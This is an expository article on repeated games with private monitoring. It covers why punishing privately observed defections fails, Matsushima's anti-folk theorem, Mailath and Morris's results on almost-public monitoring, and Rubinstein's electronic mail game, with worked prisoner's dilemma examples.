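# Private monitoring: cooperation between agents who see the same event differently

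## What private monitoring is, with a worked example

Private monitoring is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It means that in a repeated interaction, each player gets its own information about what the others did. That information may be wrong, and no player can see what information the others got. *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) gives two examples. In one, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, firms can cut their prices in secret, and each firm sees only its own sales. If a firm's sales fall, a rival may have undercut it, or customers may just have bought less. The other firms do not know that its sales fell. The second example is ordinary misperception, since people often mistake what someone else did, and the other person has no way to know about the mistake.

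*Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of the subject to this lack of common information. Two players can disagree about whether anyone defected without knowing that they disagree, which makes it hard to start or end a punishment together.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment with a version in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −g, where g is the gain from defecting, here 5/14 or about 0.36. Defecting gives a player 0.36 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two players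 who meet only once and care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 1 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because defecting in one round may lower the defector's payoffs in later rounds. The discount factor measures how much those later payoffs count. A discount factor of 0.9 can mean that a payoff in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now, or that the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each round and so lasts ten rounds on average. The calculations are the same either way.

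A strategy specifies what a player does next, or the probability of each action, after anything the player might have seen so far. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until the first sign of a defection and then defecting forever. If both players use it and both see every action correctly, each gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on from cooperating, which adds up to 10. A player who defects gets 1.36 once and then nothing. Neither player gains by defecting, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Aoyagi and colleagues give the general condition, that the discount factor must be at least g/(1 + g). With these payoffs that is 5/19, or about 0.26, well below the 0.9 used here.

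Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because either would lose 0.36 by cooperating for a round and gain nothing in return.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

A signal is what a player observes about another player's action. The three kinds of monitoring differ in whether signals can be wrong and in who sees them.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every past action correctly. Under public monitoring, signals may be wrong, but all players see the same ones. Under private monitoring, signals may be wrong and each player sees only its own. Each player must then base its decisions on its private history, the record of its own actions and signals.

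In the running example, each signal is wrong with probability 0.1. The errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the actions are given, one player's signal doesn't help predict the other's. A player who sees a false defection therefore learns nothing about whether its partner saw one.

A player can't check a doubtful signal against its earnings, because Aoyagi and colleagues made the payoff in each round depend only on the player's own action and own signal. On the scale used here, a cooperator gets about 1.17 after a good signal and loses about 0.53 after a bad one, whatever the other player did. The payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation is the average of the two, weighted by how often each signal comes up.

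### One round, and what the accused player knows

Suppose both players, A and B, cooperate. Both see cooperation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Exactly one of them sees a defection with probability 0.18, and both do with probability 0.01. So in nearly one in five such rounds, the players see different actions even though nobody defected. The chance of ten such rounds with no false signal is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12%.

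Now take the case where A's signal is the false one. B cooperated and A saw a defection.

Under public monitoring, B sees A's signal as well as its own. B knows it cooperated, so it knows A's signal is wrong, and it also knows what A is about to react to. If A defects in the next round, B can recognise the retaliation and accept it without hitting back. A still cannot tell whether B really defected, but it knows B has seen the same signal. The two can therefore follow a common rule about when a punishment starts and how many rounds it lasts.

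Under private monitoring, B sees only its own signal, which showed A cooperating. When A retaliates, nothing in B's private history explains it, so it looks to B like an unprovoked defection.

Suppose B knows for certain that A plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the action last observed. In the second round, B sees a defection. One explanation is that A got a false signal in the first round and retaliated, and B saw the retaliation correctly. This has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The other is that A saw cooperation and cooperated again, but B's own signal was false. This has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two explanations are equally likely, so B cannot tell whether A defected, even though it knows A's strategy. If B did not know the strategy, it would also have to consider that A had started to cheat.

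If B also plays tit-for-tat, it just copies what it saw and does none of this reasoning. If there are no more false signals, the game then runs as follows.

| Round | A does | A sees | B does | B sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defection (false) | cooperates | cooperation |
| 2 | defects | cooperation | cooperates | defection |
| 3 | cooperates | defection | defects | cooperation |
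| 4 | defects | cooperation | cooperates | defection |
| 5 | cooperates | defection | defects | cooperation |

Each player's history shows the other defecting first. Each player's payoff alternates between 1.36 and −0.36, averaging 0.5 a round, half of what they earned before.

Only another false signal can break the pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. If B had failed to notice A's defection in round 2, both would have cooperated in round 3 and continued to do so until the next false signal. If A had instead mistaken B's cooperation for a second defection, both would have defected in round 3. With all such errors included, a tit-for-tat player facing another cooperates with probability 1 in the first round, 0.9 in the second, 0.82 in the third and about 0.57 by the tenth. In the long run the probability settles at one half, the same as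 if each player tossed a coin every round, even though tit-for-tat defects only in response to a perceived defection.

### Perception errors and implementation errors

A made a perception error. B carried out the action it intended, but A observed it wrongly. In an implementation error, a player carries out an action other than the one it intended. The two errors need different remedies, though it is easy to lump them together as "noise" because either can set off the same feud between tit-for-tat players.

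Herrera and Kydd (2024), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, use cases from international relations to distinguish implementation errors from perception errors. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said it had meant to hit a Serbian government building but had used an out-of-date map. If so, this was an implementation error, and both governments could see that the bombs had hit the embassy. Their example of a perception error is a hypothetical state that is fighting rebels and suspects a neighbour of helping them. After a big attack, the state concludes that the neighbour must be involved, but the neighbour knows that it sent nothing. Herrera and Kydd add that two states can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it counts as a defection.

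A strategy called contrite tit-for-tat shows why the difference matters. It tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing without losing that status. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing until they next cooperate. A player using the strategy cooperates unless only the other player is in bad standing. Suppose B defects by accident. Both players now record B as in bad standing. In the next round, A defects as punishment while B cooperates, which restores B's good standing. In the round after that, both cooperate again.

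The repair fails after a perception error, because contrition only works if the guilty player knows that it is guilty. A wrongly thinks B is in bad standing and punishes it. B has cooperated all along, so it thinks that it is in good standing and that A has just lost good standing by punishing it. B then punishes A, A sees this as a new offence, and the players repeat the pattern in the table above. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) reached the same conclusion in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, finding that contrite tit-for-tat copes very well with mistaken moves but breaks down under mistaken perceptions.

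Because of this, results about implementation errors do not carry over to private monitoring without further argument. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, for instance, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran experiments in which a computer reversed some of the players' intended moves. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but saw only the move that resulted from their partner's choice. Both players therefore had the same correct list of moves and could be unsure only about each other's intentions. This is public monitoring, which poses a milder problem than the one B has.

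Signals can also be wrong in a defector's favour. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* includes a model in which observers sometimes mistake a defection for cooperation, on the grounds that defectors have a reason to mislead bystanders. In the running example, one defection in ten passes for cooperation.

### Strategies that punish less

Because some bad signals are false, it matters how much a strategy punishes, and researchers often use two terms to describe this. A strategy is lenient if it does not always punish a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. A strategy can have either property without the other. Fudenberg and his co-authors took up the idea of leniency after many of their subjects reported giving an opponent the benefit of the doubt the first time.

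| Strategy | Rule | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first bad signal, then defect forever | no | no |
| Lenient grim trigger | As grim trigger, but wait for two or three bad signals in a row | yes | no |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the action last observed | no | yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only after two bad signals in a row | yes | yes |
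| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but answer a bad signal with cooperation some of the time | yes | yes |

Boerlijst and colleagues describe a generous tit-for-tat that answers two thirds of defections with defection and ignores the rest. In the running example, two players using this strategy each cooperate in about 86% of rounds in the long run, compared with 50% for two tit-for-tat players, because ignoring a defection can end a feud. The generous strategy is also easier to exploit. Against an opponent who always defects, it still cooperates in 40% of rounds, while tit-for-tat does so in only 10%.

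These figures show how pairs of players fare if they stick to the strategy, but not whether a player would want to stick to it. Under private monitoring, players often have an incentive to deviate from strategies that rely on simple punishments.

### The folk theorem

Put simply, the folk theorem is that patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for each of them than the worst the others can impose. It got its name because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, and it now has many versions.

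In the running example, the worst payoff one player can impose on the other is 0, by defecting all the time. The players can therefore achieve steady cooperation, which gives each of them 1 a round. They could also settle on an unequal pattern in which A defects in every tenth round and B tolerates it because the alternative is 0. A would then get about 1.04 a round and B about 0.86.

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), Fudenberg and Maskin proved a folk theorem for any two-player game with perfect monitoring. With more players, they needed a further condition called "full dimensionality", which roughly means that the group can reward or punish one member without doing the same to everyone else.

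Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the result to public monitoring. Their central condition is that there are actions from which a deviation by any one player never produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by any other. The players can then infer from the statistics who is more likely to have deviated, and punish that player. The running example meets this condition when its signals are public, because a defection by A makes bad signals about A more common without changing the signals about B.

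Both theorems apply to players who are patient enough, and at a fixed discount factor noise can still greatly reduce payoffs. If the signals are public and both players use grim trigger, permanent defection begins after the first round with a false signal, and each round has a 0.19 probability of producing one. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that the average payoff drops from 1 to about 0.37. A more lenient strategy, which starts a punishment only with a small probability after a bad signal, gives a higher average payoff. The theorems also don't imply that anyone will cooperate, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium in every case.

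When signals are public, the players can always agree on whether they are cooperating or punishing, even if the signals are wrong. Under private monitoring, they have no common record on which to base that agreement. In 2000, Sekiguchi described private monitoring as the one class of repeated games still without a folk theorem, and later proofs required strategies that work without a common record.

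## Why punishing a privately observed defection does not pay

### The cost of punishment when signals are public

Public noise makes punishment expensive, but it does not stop punishment from working. Suppose that both players in the running example use grim trigger and see both signals. Write V for the average payoff per round. This round's payoff of 1 has a weight of 0.1, and the future has a weight of 0.9. Both signals are good with probability 0.81, in which case the future is worth V, and otherwise it is worth nothing. So V = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81 × V. With a discount factor of δ and an error probability of ε, the general formula is

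V = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)),

which gives the 0.37 mentioned earlier. A player who defects gets 1.36 in that round, but then both signals are good with probability only 0.09, and the player's average payoff falls to about 0.17. Neither player wants to defect, so grim trigger is an equilibrium.

Defecting forever after the first bad signal does poorly, because that signal arrives after about five rounds even if nobody ever defects. At a discount factor of 0.99, the average payoff is only 0.05. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that the average payoff goes to zero as the players become more patient. False signals end cooperation just as soon for patient players, who care more about the endless defection that follows.

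The punishment is also far larger than it needs to be. Wolitzky's "tolerant grim trigger" starts permanent defection only with some probability after a bad signal. In the running example, a probability of just over 6% is enough to deter defection, and the average payoff rises to 0.91. The players need a random draw that both can see, so that they either both start punishing or both keep cooperating. More patience does not raise the average payoff further, because more patient players can punish with a smaller probability but lose more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel out.

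Other public rules also do better than grim trigger. All of those below are equilibria with the payoffs and errors of the running example.

| Rule when both players see both signals | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Defect forever after any bad signal | 0.37 |
| Defect for two rounds after any bad signal, then cooperate again | 0.75 |
| Defect for one round after any bad signal, then cooperate again | 0.85 |
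| Defect forever, with probability 6%, after a round with any bad signal | 0.91 |
| Defect forever, with probability 52%, after a round in which both signals are bad | 0.96 |
| Pay the other player a fine of 0.5 after a bad signal about oneself | 1.00 |

The last rule follows another of Wolitzky's examples, in which players can make payments that both observe, and a refusal to pay triggers permanent defection. Cooperators sometimes pay fines for things they did not do, but they receive as much in fines on average. Defecting raises a player's expected fine by 0.40 but gains it only 0.36. Fines move money from one player to the other without reducing the pair's total, whereas mutual defection makes both poorer.

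### Why a player ignores a private bad signal

Now suppose each player sees only its own signal. A and B both use grim trigger and cooperate in round 1, and A gets a bad signal. Grim trigger requires A to defect forever from then on, but A's incentive to do so depends on what it believes about B.

If the two strategies form an equilibrium, A knows B's strategy, which is to cooperate in round 1 with certainty. A therefore gives a defection by B zero probability before seeing the signal. Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero if it has another possible explanation, and this signal does, because one signal in ten is false. A concludes that B cooperated and that the signal was an error.

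B does not know about the error. A cooperated, so B saw cooperation with probability 0.9, and A's signal does not change that probability because the errors are independent. B will therefore probably cooperate again. If A defects, B will probably notice and start its own permanent punishment.

From round 2 onwards, on a scale where unbroken cooperation is worth 10, defecting forever gives A about 1.3, while cooperating forever, whatever signals come in, gives about 2.9. The second figure allows for the one-in-ten chance that B also got a false signal and has already stopped cooperating, and for false signals B may get later. Cooperating until A gets two further bad signals in a row gives about 4.3. Immediate defection would be A's best choice only if A thought it at least 88% likely that B had stopped cooperating.

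So A ignores the signal, and B would do the same in A's place. But if A will ignore a bad signal, B can defect in round 1 and collect the extra 0.36 without being punished. A can do this too, so both players defect in round 1 and the strategies are not an equilibrium.

Aoyagi and colleagues point out that, by this argument, a player facing a harsh partner has to be lenient. The faster B is to punish, the more A stands to lose by reacting to a signal that B does not know about.

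More accurate signals do not make punishment worthwhile. Suppose only one signal in a thousand is false. A bad signal is then very unlikely, but A should still attribute it to error, because B's strategy rules out defection. The signal would prove that B defected only if errors were impossible. A is also 99.9% sure that B saw cooperation, which gives A even more reason to keep cooperating. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) conclude in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the monitoring is.

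An example in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) shows that A holds back because it would be punishing alone, not because defecting in itself would leave it worse off. Two traders exchange lychees for mangoes over two seasons. Each can send good fruit or cheaper, poor fruit, and good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. In the second season they can either trade poor fruit or not trade at all. Trading is better for both, but whichever choice they both make, neither gains by switching alone.

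If both traders can see how all the fruit arrived, they can agree to send good fruit in the first season and to trade in the second only if both shipments arrived in good condition. Each trader then knows what the other will do, and the threat of no trade gives both a reason to send good fruit in the first season. If each sees only the fruit it receives, the plan fails. A trader who receives spoiled fruit believes that its partner sent good fruit, almost certainly received good fruit, and is getting ready to trade. Refusing to trade would lose the trader a season's profit, so it trades anyway. Both can foresee this, so neither sends good fruit in the first season.

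### Matsushima's anti-folk theorem

Matsushima (1991), in *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, a four-page paper, turned this reasoning into a general result. Its subtitle calls the result an "anti-folk theorem", because it rules out nearly everything that a folk theorem would allow. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, states it with these assumptions:

- The one-round game has only one equilibrium, and nobody randomises in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual defection.
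- The signals are conditionally independent.
- Every signal can occur after every combination of actions, so no signal ever proves anything. Game theorists call this "full support".
- The players use pure strategies, which means that they never randomise.
- If two private histories leave a player with the same beliefs about the other players' histories, the player behaves in the same way after both. Wolitzky calls this "independence of irrelevant information".

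Under these assumptions, the only equilibrium of the repeated game is to play the one-round equilibrium in every round, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players always defect. This holds for any discount factor, so making the players more patient does not make cooperation possible, unlike in a folk theorem.

The proof starts with round 1, where each player knows what the other will do because neither randomises. The signals are independent, so A's belief about what B saw is the same whether A's own signal is good or bad. By the last assumption, A then behaves the same way after either signal, and so does B. Nothing that happens in round 1 therefore affects later play, so each player defects, because defecting gives the highest payoff in that round alone. The actions in round 2 are now also known in advance, so the same argument applies to round 2, then to round 3, and so on.

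The last assumption follows from strict incentives. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates from it does worse. A's best plan depends on what B will do, and so on what A believes about B's history. If those beliefs are the same after a good signal as after a bad one, the best plan is the same too. Strictness means there is only one best plan, so A must follow it after either signal. A could choose between cooperating and defecting based on the signal only if both were equally good for it.

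With independent signals, then, no strict equilibrium can support cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This matters because a small change in payoffs or beliefs leaves a player's best choice unchanged in a strict equilibrium, but can alter it in an equilibrium that rests on exact indifference. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, note that folk theorems for private monitoring without communication usually rely on equilibria that are not strict.

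### Why forgiveness falls out of step

If the players punish anyway, perhaps out of habit or because someone has programmed them to, they also need a way to stop. A fixed term seems a natural answer. Each player defects for two rounds after a bad signal, ignores all signals during those rounds, and then goes back to cooperating. With public signals, this rule gave an average payoff of 0.75.

Both players cooperate through round 5, when A sees a false signal that B defected. There are no other errors. The table compares what happens if only A sees that signal with what happens if both do.

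| Round | A, private signals | B, private signals | A, public signals | B, public signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 7 | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| 8 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 9 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 10 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
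| 11 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

With public signals, both players start their punishment in round 6 and both finish it in round 7. They cooperate again from round 8.

With private signals, A punishes in rounds 6 and 7. B does not know that A received a false signal, so it sees A defect in round 6 and punishes in rounds 7 and 8. A returns to cooperation in round 8, but B is still punishing. A takes B's defection as a new offence and punishes in rounds 9 and 10. B returns to cooperation in round 9, sees A defecting, and punishes in rounds 10 and 11. The pattern repeats every three rounds, and the players never cooperate in the same round. In each cycle, each player gets 1.36, 0 and −0.36 in some order, an average of one third per round.

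Changing the length of the punishment does not solve this. If each punishment lasts T rounds, the cycle lasts T + 1 rounds and the average payoff is 1/(T + 1). With one-round punishments, the players alternate defections, as two tit-for-tat players do in a feud, and average 0.5. Longer punishments lower the average.

Only further errors can end the cycle. If A fails to notice B's defection in round 8, for example, both cooperate in round 9. With errors at the usual rate, two players using the two-round rule both cooperate in about 16% of rounds in the long run, compared with 72% when the signals are public.

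The two-round rule fails for the same reason as grim trigger, which is that a player does better by not punishing. Two players who follow the rule each get about 0.45 a round in the long run. If one of them always cooperates instead, that player gets about 0.77, because it no longer provokes the other by punishing. With tit-for-tat, the same switch raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.86. But when one player always cooperates, the other has a reason to defect.

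In *Plausible Cooperation*, Compte and Postlewaite (2010) study these problems in a model where each player is either "normal" or "upset" and chooses only what to do in each mood. Suppose a bad signal makes a player upset and a good signal makes it normal again. Cooperating when normal and defecting when upset then amounts to tit-for-tat. They prove that in this setup, for almost every error rate, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect.

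The rule can be changed so that upset players calm down only when a random public event occurs. Since both players see the event, they return to cooperation together. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but only if the gain from defecting is neither too large nor too small. The upper limit is familiar: above it, players do better by defecting all the time. The lower limit is specific to private monitoring. A player who keeps cooperating after a bad signal risks being exploited by a partner who is already upset, and if the expected loss is too small, players won't punish.

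Suppose the public event occurs in 30% of rounds. When signals are almost perfect, the gain must be between 0.7 and about 2.3, on the scale where mutual cooperation gives 1. When one signal in ten is wrong, the lower limit is about 0.375, so the gain of 0.357 in the running example is slightly too small. The lower limit rises as signals improve, because a bad signal during cooperation is then less likely to mean that the partner is already upset.

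### Which assumptions matter

The argument for ignoring a bad signal assumes A is certain that B cooperated. If B sometimes defects on purpose, a bad signal is evidence of defection. It raises a 1% chance that B defected in round 1 to about 8%, which is still far too low to make punishment worthwhile. In the running example, against a B who otherwise uses grim trigger, the chance that B set out to defect from the start would have to be about 42% or more. Bhaskar and van Damme call this "Orwellian" because cooperation then requires some defection. Mixed-strategy equilibria, in which players randomise, make use of this.

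Conditional independence matters because A then cannot learn anything about B's signal from its own. If errors usually affect both players at once, A can infer from a bad signal that B probably saw one too, and the two can start a punishment together. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call conditional independence "a special and admittedly non-generic property", because real signals are nearly always at least slightly correlated. But in the fruit trade, Bhaskar and van Damme find that pure strategies still cannot support good fruit unless the two traders' signals are highly correlated.

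The assumption that players ignore irrelevant information can also be dropped. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it is willing to base its choice on a signal even when the signal gives it no information. Wolitzky doubts that people would behave like this. An indifferent player seems as likely to act on a passing whim as on an old signal that it knows to be false.

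Cavounidis and colleagues make a related objection. They drop the ban on randomising and the assumption about irrelevant information, and instead require strategies to remain optimal at every discount factor above some level. For the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals and full support, they prove that permanent defection is again the only outcome. A player is indifferent only if the gain from defecting now exactly equals the discounted loss later, so a player who is indifferent at a discount factor of 0.9 is not indifferent at 0.91. Equilibria that use indifference to get around Matsushima's theorem therefore require players to know exactly how much they value the future, or how likely the game is to continue.

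Players might also have mistaken beliefs. In Jehiel and Samuelson's model, players predict a partner's behaviour from records of earlier games, which list the actions but not the signals. They treat all histories that contain a defection as alike, so they expect any defection to lead to a lasting drop in cooperation, much as under grim trigger. This expectation can keep them cooperating, although a player who understood the partner's strategy would not expect such a drop.

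Finally, the theorem assumes that the players cannot talk. If they can report their signals, the reports may give them the common record they lack, provided they have a reason to be truthful.

In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) prove a different result, also called an anti-folk theorem, for games with many players. Cooperation fails in these games, even when signals are public, because one player's action hardly changes anyone's signals, so the others cannot detect a defection well enough to deter it. In Matsushima's setting, the signals can be very informative about what a player did, but cooperation fails because nobody has a reason to act on them.

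Matsushima's theorem does not rule out all cooperation under private monitoring. Sugaya (2012) proved a folk theorem for a broad class of private signals without communication. The proof uses strategies much more complicated than grim trigger or a fixed term of punishment.

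## When the players' observations almost agree

Matsushima's theorem assumes that a player who gets a bad signal learns nothing from it about what the other player saw. Many real signals do carry this information. For example, two partners who read the results of the same project will usually read the same thing. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, asked how closely players' signals must agree for them to punish and forgive together. They found that this coordination depends less on the amount of agreement than on how long a signal keeps affecting the players' strategies.

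### What "almost public" means

Suppose A and B share a project, which succeeds or fails in each round. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.2 if only one does and 0.1 if neither does. On average, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The payoffs are Mailath and Morris's, and the probabilities are illustrative. The discount factor is 0.9, as before.

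If both partners see the result correctly, monitoring is public. They share the same signal of what they did, even though it is noisy. If each partner instead independently misreads the result one time in a thousand, monitoring is private, although the two readings agree 99.8% of the time.

To compare the two games, Mailath and Morris give each player a signalling function, which assigns the player's private signals to public ones. Several private signals can correspond to the same public signal, and some may correspond to none. Monitoring is almost public if two conditions hold for a small number ε, whatever actions the players take:

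- For each public signal, the probability that everyone's private signal corresponds to it is within ε of that signal's probability in the public game.
- A player whose private signal corresponds to a public one believes, with probability at least 1 − ε, that everyone else's signal corresponds to it too.

The second condition is stricter than a high overall rate of agreement, because disagreements have to be rare even compared with the rarest signal. If both partners cooperate and A reads a failure, A is about 99% sure that B read one too. If the project failed only one time in a thousand when both cooperated, the readings would still agree 99.8% of the time. But A would be only 50% sure that B had also read a failure, because misreadings would be as common as real failures.

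### Rules with a short memory

A strategy has bounded recall if each action depends only on the last L signals, where L is fixed. For example, L is 1 for the strategy of cooperating in the first round and after every success, and defecting after every failure.

With public signals, this rule is a strict equilibrium with an average payoff of 1.36. After a success, a partner who defects gains 1 immediately but loses 4.5 in expected future payoffs, because the project will then probably fail. After a failure, a partner who cooperates alone gives up 1 to raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, which is worth only 0.64.

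With private signals, A's best response to reading a failure depends on what B read. A does slightly better by defecting if B also read a failure, but much better by cooperating if B read a success. A should therefore defect only if it is fairly sure that B read a failure.

| Chance of misreading the result | How sure A is, after a failure, that B read one too | How sure A needs to be | Is the rule an equilibrium? |
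|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 91% | yes |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 89% | yes |
| 1 in 50 | 83% | 87% | no |

Mailath and Morris prove that, for any strict equilibrium of the public game with bounded recall, the same strategies remain an equilibrium under almost-public monitoring if ε is small enough, with nearly the same payoffs. In their proof, a player's state is whatever the player must keep track of to follow the strategy, such as whether they are currently cooperating or punishing. Because recall is bounded, players who got the same last L signals are in the same state, even if their earlier signals differed. If ε is small enough, each player is nearly sure that the others got the same L signals. Because the equilibrium is strict, the small remaining doubt does not change anyone's best choice.

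### A disagreement that never expires

Grim trigger does not have bounded recall, because one failure affects play forever. The probability of success is p when both players cooperate, q when one does and r when neither does. With public signals, grim trigger is a strict equilibrium if the discount factor is above 1/(3p − 2q). In the example this threshold is about 0.43, and the discount factor is well above it.

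Suppose each partner misreads one result in a thousand, and A reads a failure in round 1. A starts to defect and is 99% sure that B has done the same. Then the project succeeds several times in a row. Since A is defecting, a success has probability 0.2 if B is still cooperating and 0.1 if B is not. Each success therefore roughly doubles the odds that B missed the failure and is still cooperating.

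| Successes in a row since A read a failure | A's probability that B is still cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 10 | 89% |

If B is still cooperating, A can expect to gain nearly 7 in total by starting grim trigger afresh instead of defecting forever. If B is defecting, A can expect to lose about 1.2 by starting afresh, because A cooperates alone until the next failure, and the project still succeeds one time in five. So starting afresh is better once the probability that B is cooperating passes about 15%, which happens after five successes. Grim trigger requires A to defect anyway, so it is not an equilibrium.

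Better signals only delay the problem. If the partners misread one result in a million, A's initial suspicion is a thousand times smaller, but about ten more successes make up for that, because each one doubles the odds. Grim trigger prescribes defection however long the run of successes. Mailath and Morris show that it fails in this way whenever q is greater than r, however small the noise. Ordinarily q is greater than r, meaning that one partner's effort makes success more likely even if the other does nothing.

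If B is defecting, such a run of five successes has a probability of one in 100,000, so a player who sticks to grim trigger loses almost nothing on average. Mailath and Morris considered repairing the strategy by changing what it prescribes after just these histories, but they found that this seems to require further changes elsewhere, until the strategy no longer resembles the public one.

If q is less than r, grim trigger can survive. Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.3 when neither partner cooperates, perhaps because half-finished work does more harm than none. A success after A has defected is then evidence that B is defecting too. A failure is evidence that B was still cooperating, but B will almost certainly see that failure as well and start to defect.

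This protection disappears if A's signals contain more detail. Suppose A can also see whether a success came early or late. An early success has probability 0.1 if B is cooperating and 0.05 if B is defecting, and a late success has probability 0.1 if B is cooperating and 0.25 if B is defecting. Grim trigger treats all successes alike, but a run of early ones again convinces A that B is still cooperating. The extra detail does not affect how often the partners agree about success and failure, so the monitoring is just as close to public as before.

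### The general result

Mailath and Morris extend the argument to what they call separating strategies. Under such a strategy, some sequence of public signals never lets players who start in different states reach the same state, and keeps them choosing different actions again and again. Grim trigger is separating because, during an endless run of successes, a player who is cooperating continues to cooperate and one who is defecting continues to defect.

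They also require at least one player's private signals to be "rich". Roughly, for any actions the others take and any public signal that occurs, this player can get private signals that correspond to that public signal and, taken together, are stronger evidence for those actions than for any alternative.

The troublesome history begins with a player who is in one state and gives a small probability to all the others being in a different one. The construction uses a cycle of public signals that brings each side back to the state it started in. Of the private signals that correspond to this cycle, the player sees those that favour the unlikely possibility. With each repetition of the cycle, the player gives that possibility a higher probability, until the player is nearly certain that everyone else is in the other state. The player's best choice is then to switch to that state too, but the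 strategy prescribes something else.

This is hard to make precise. As signals get closer to public, the player starts with a smaller suspicion and needs a longer history to build it up. But over a longer history, the others have more chances to get a different signal and change state. The cycle solves this because the same short sequence works whatever the starting suspicion, so Mailath and Morris do not have to redesign it each time the noise shrinks.

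Mailath and Morris conclude that a strict public equilibrium fails under rich, almost-public monitoring if its strategies are separating and have finitely many states. Strategies that are not separating and also lack bounded recall are hard to find. They give one example, which also fails, and know of none that survives.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives a well-known example of how differently people may act when they nearly have common knowledge than when they fully have it. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

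In Rubinstein's game, two players each choose once whether to stay or go. The right choice depends on which of two games they are in. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | Both stay | Both go | Only one goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 1 each | 0 each | −2 for the one who goes, 0 for the other |
| Special game | 0 each | 1 each | −2 for the one who goes, 0 for the other |

The special game is the less likely one, and only A learns which game they are playing. If it is the special game, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent. On average, the computers send 100 messages in total.

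Suppose A stays in the ordinary game. If B gets no message, B is nearly sure the game is the ordinary one, so B stays. Now suppose the game is the special one, and A's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or B's confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B stays. Going therefore gives A an expected payoff of at most about −0.51, while staying gives 0, so A stays. The same reasoning then applies to B after one confirmation, to A after two messages, and so on.

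Both players therefore stay no matter how many messages get through, even when each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, that going together would benefit both. If the game were common knowledge, they could both go and get 1 each. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players.

When signals are almost public, each player is nearly sure what the others saw. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, a player always thinks there is less than a 50% chance that their last message got through. Mailath and Morris describe this difference using Monderer and Samet's concept of a "p-evident" event, which is one that everyone gives a probability of at least p whenever it happens. In the project, the event that both partners read a failure is about 0.99-evident when both have cooperated. Strategies with bounded recall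 require this kind of confidence only about a few recent signals. Under grim trigger, however, A can be 99% sure of B's state in one round and badly mistaken about it several rounds later.

### What a short memory costs

Economists usually study bounded recall as a model of limited memory, and a language model's context window would be one example. Under almost-public monitoring, players may want a short memory even if they could remember everything. In the project, players with a short memory earn at least as much as they would with grim trigger, which has an average payoff of only 1.05 with public signals.

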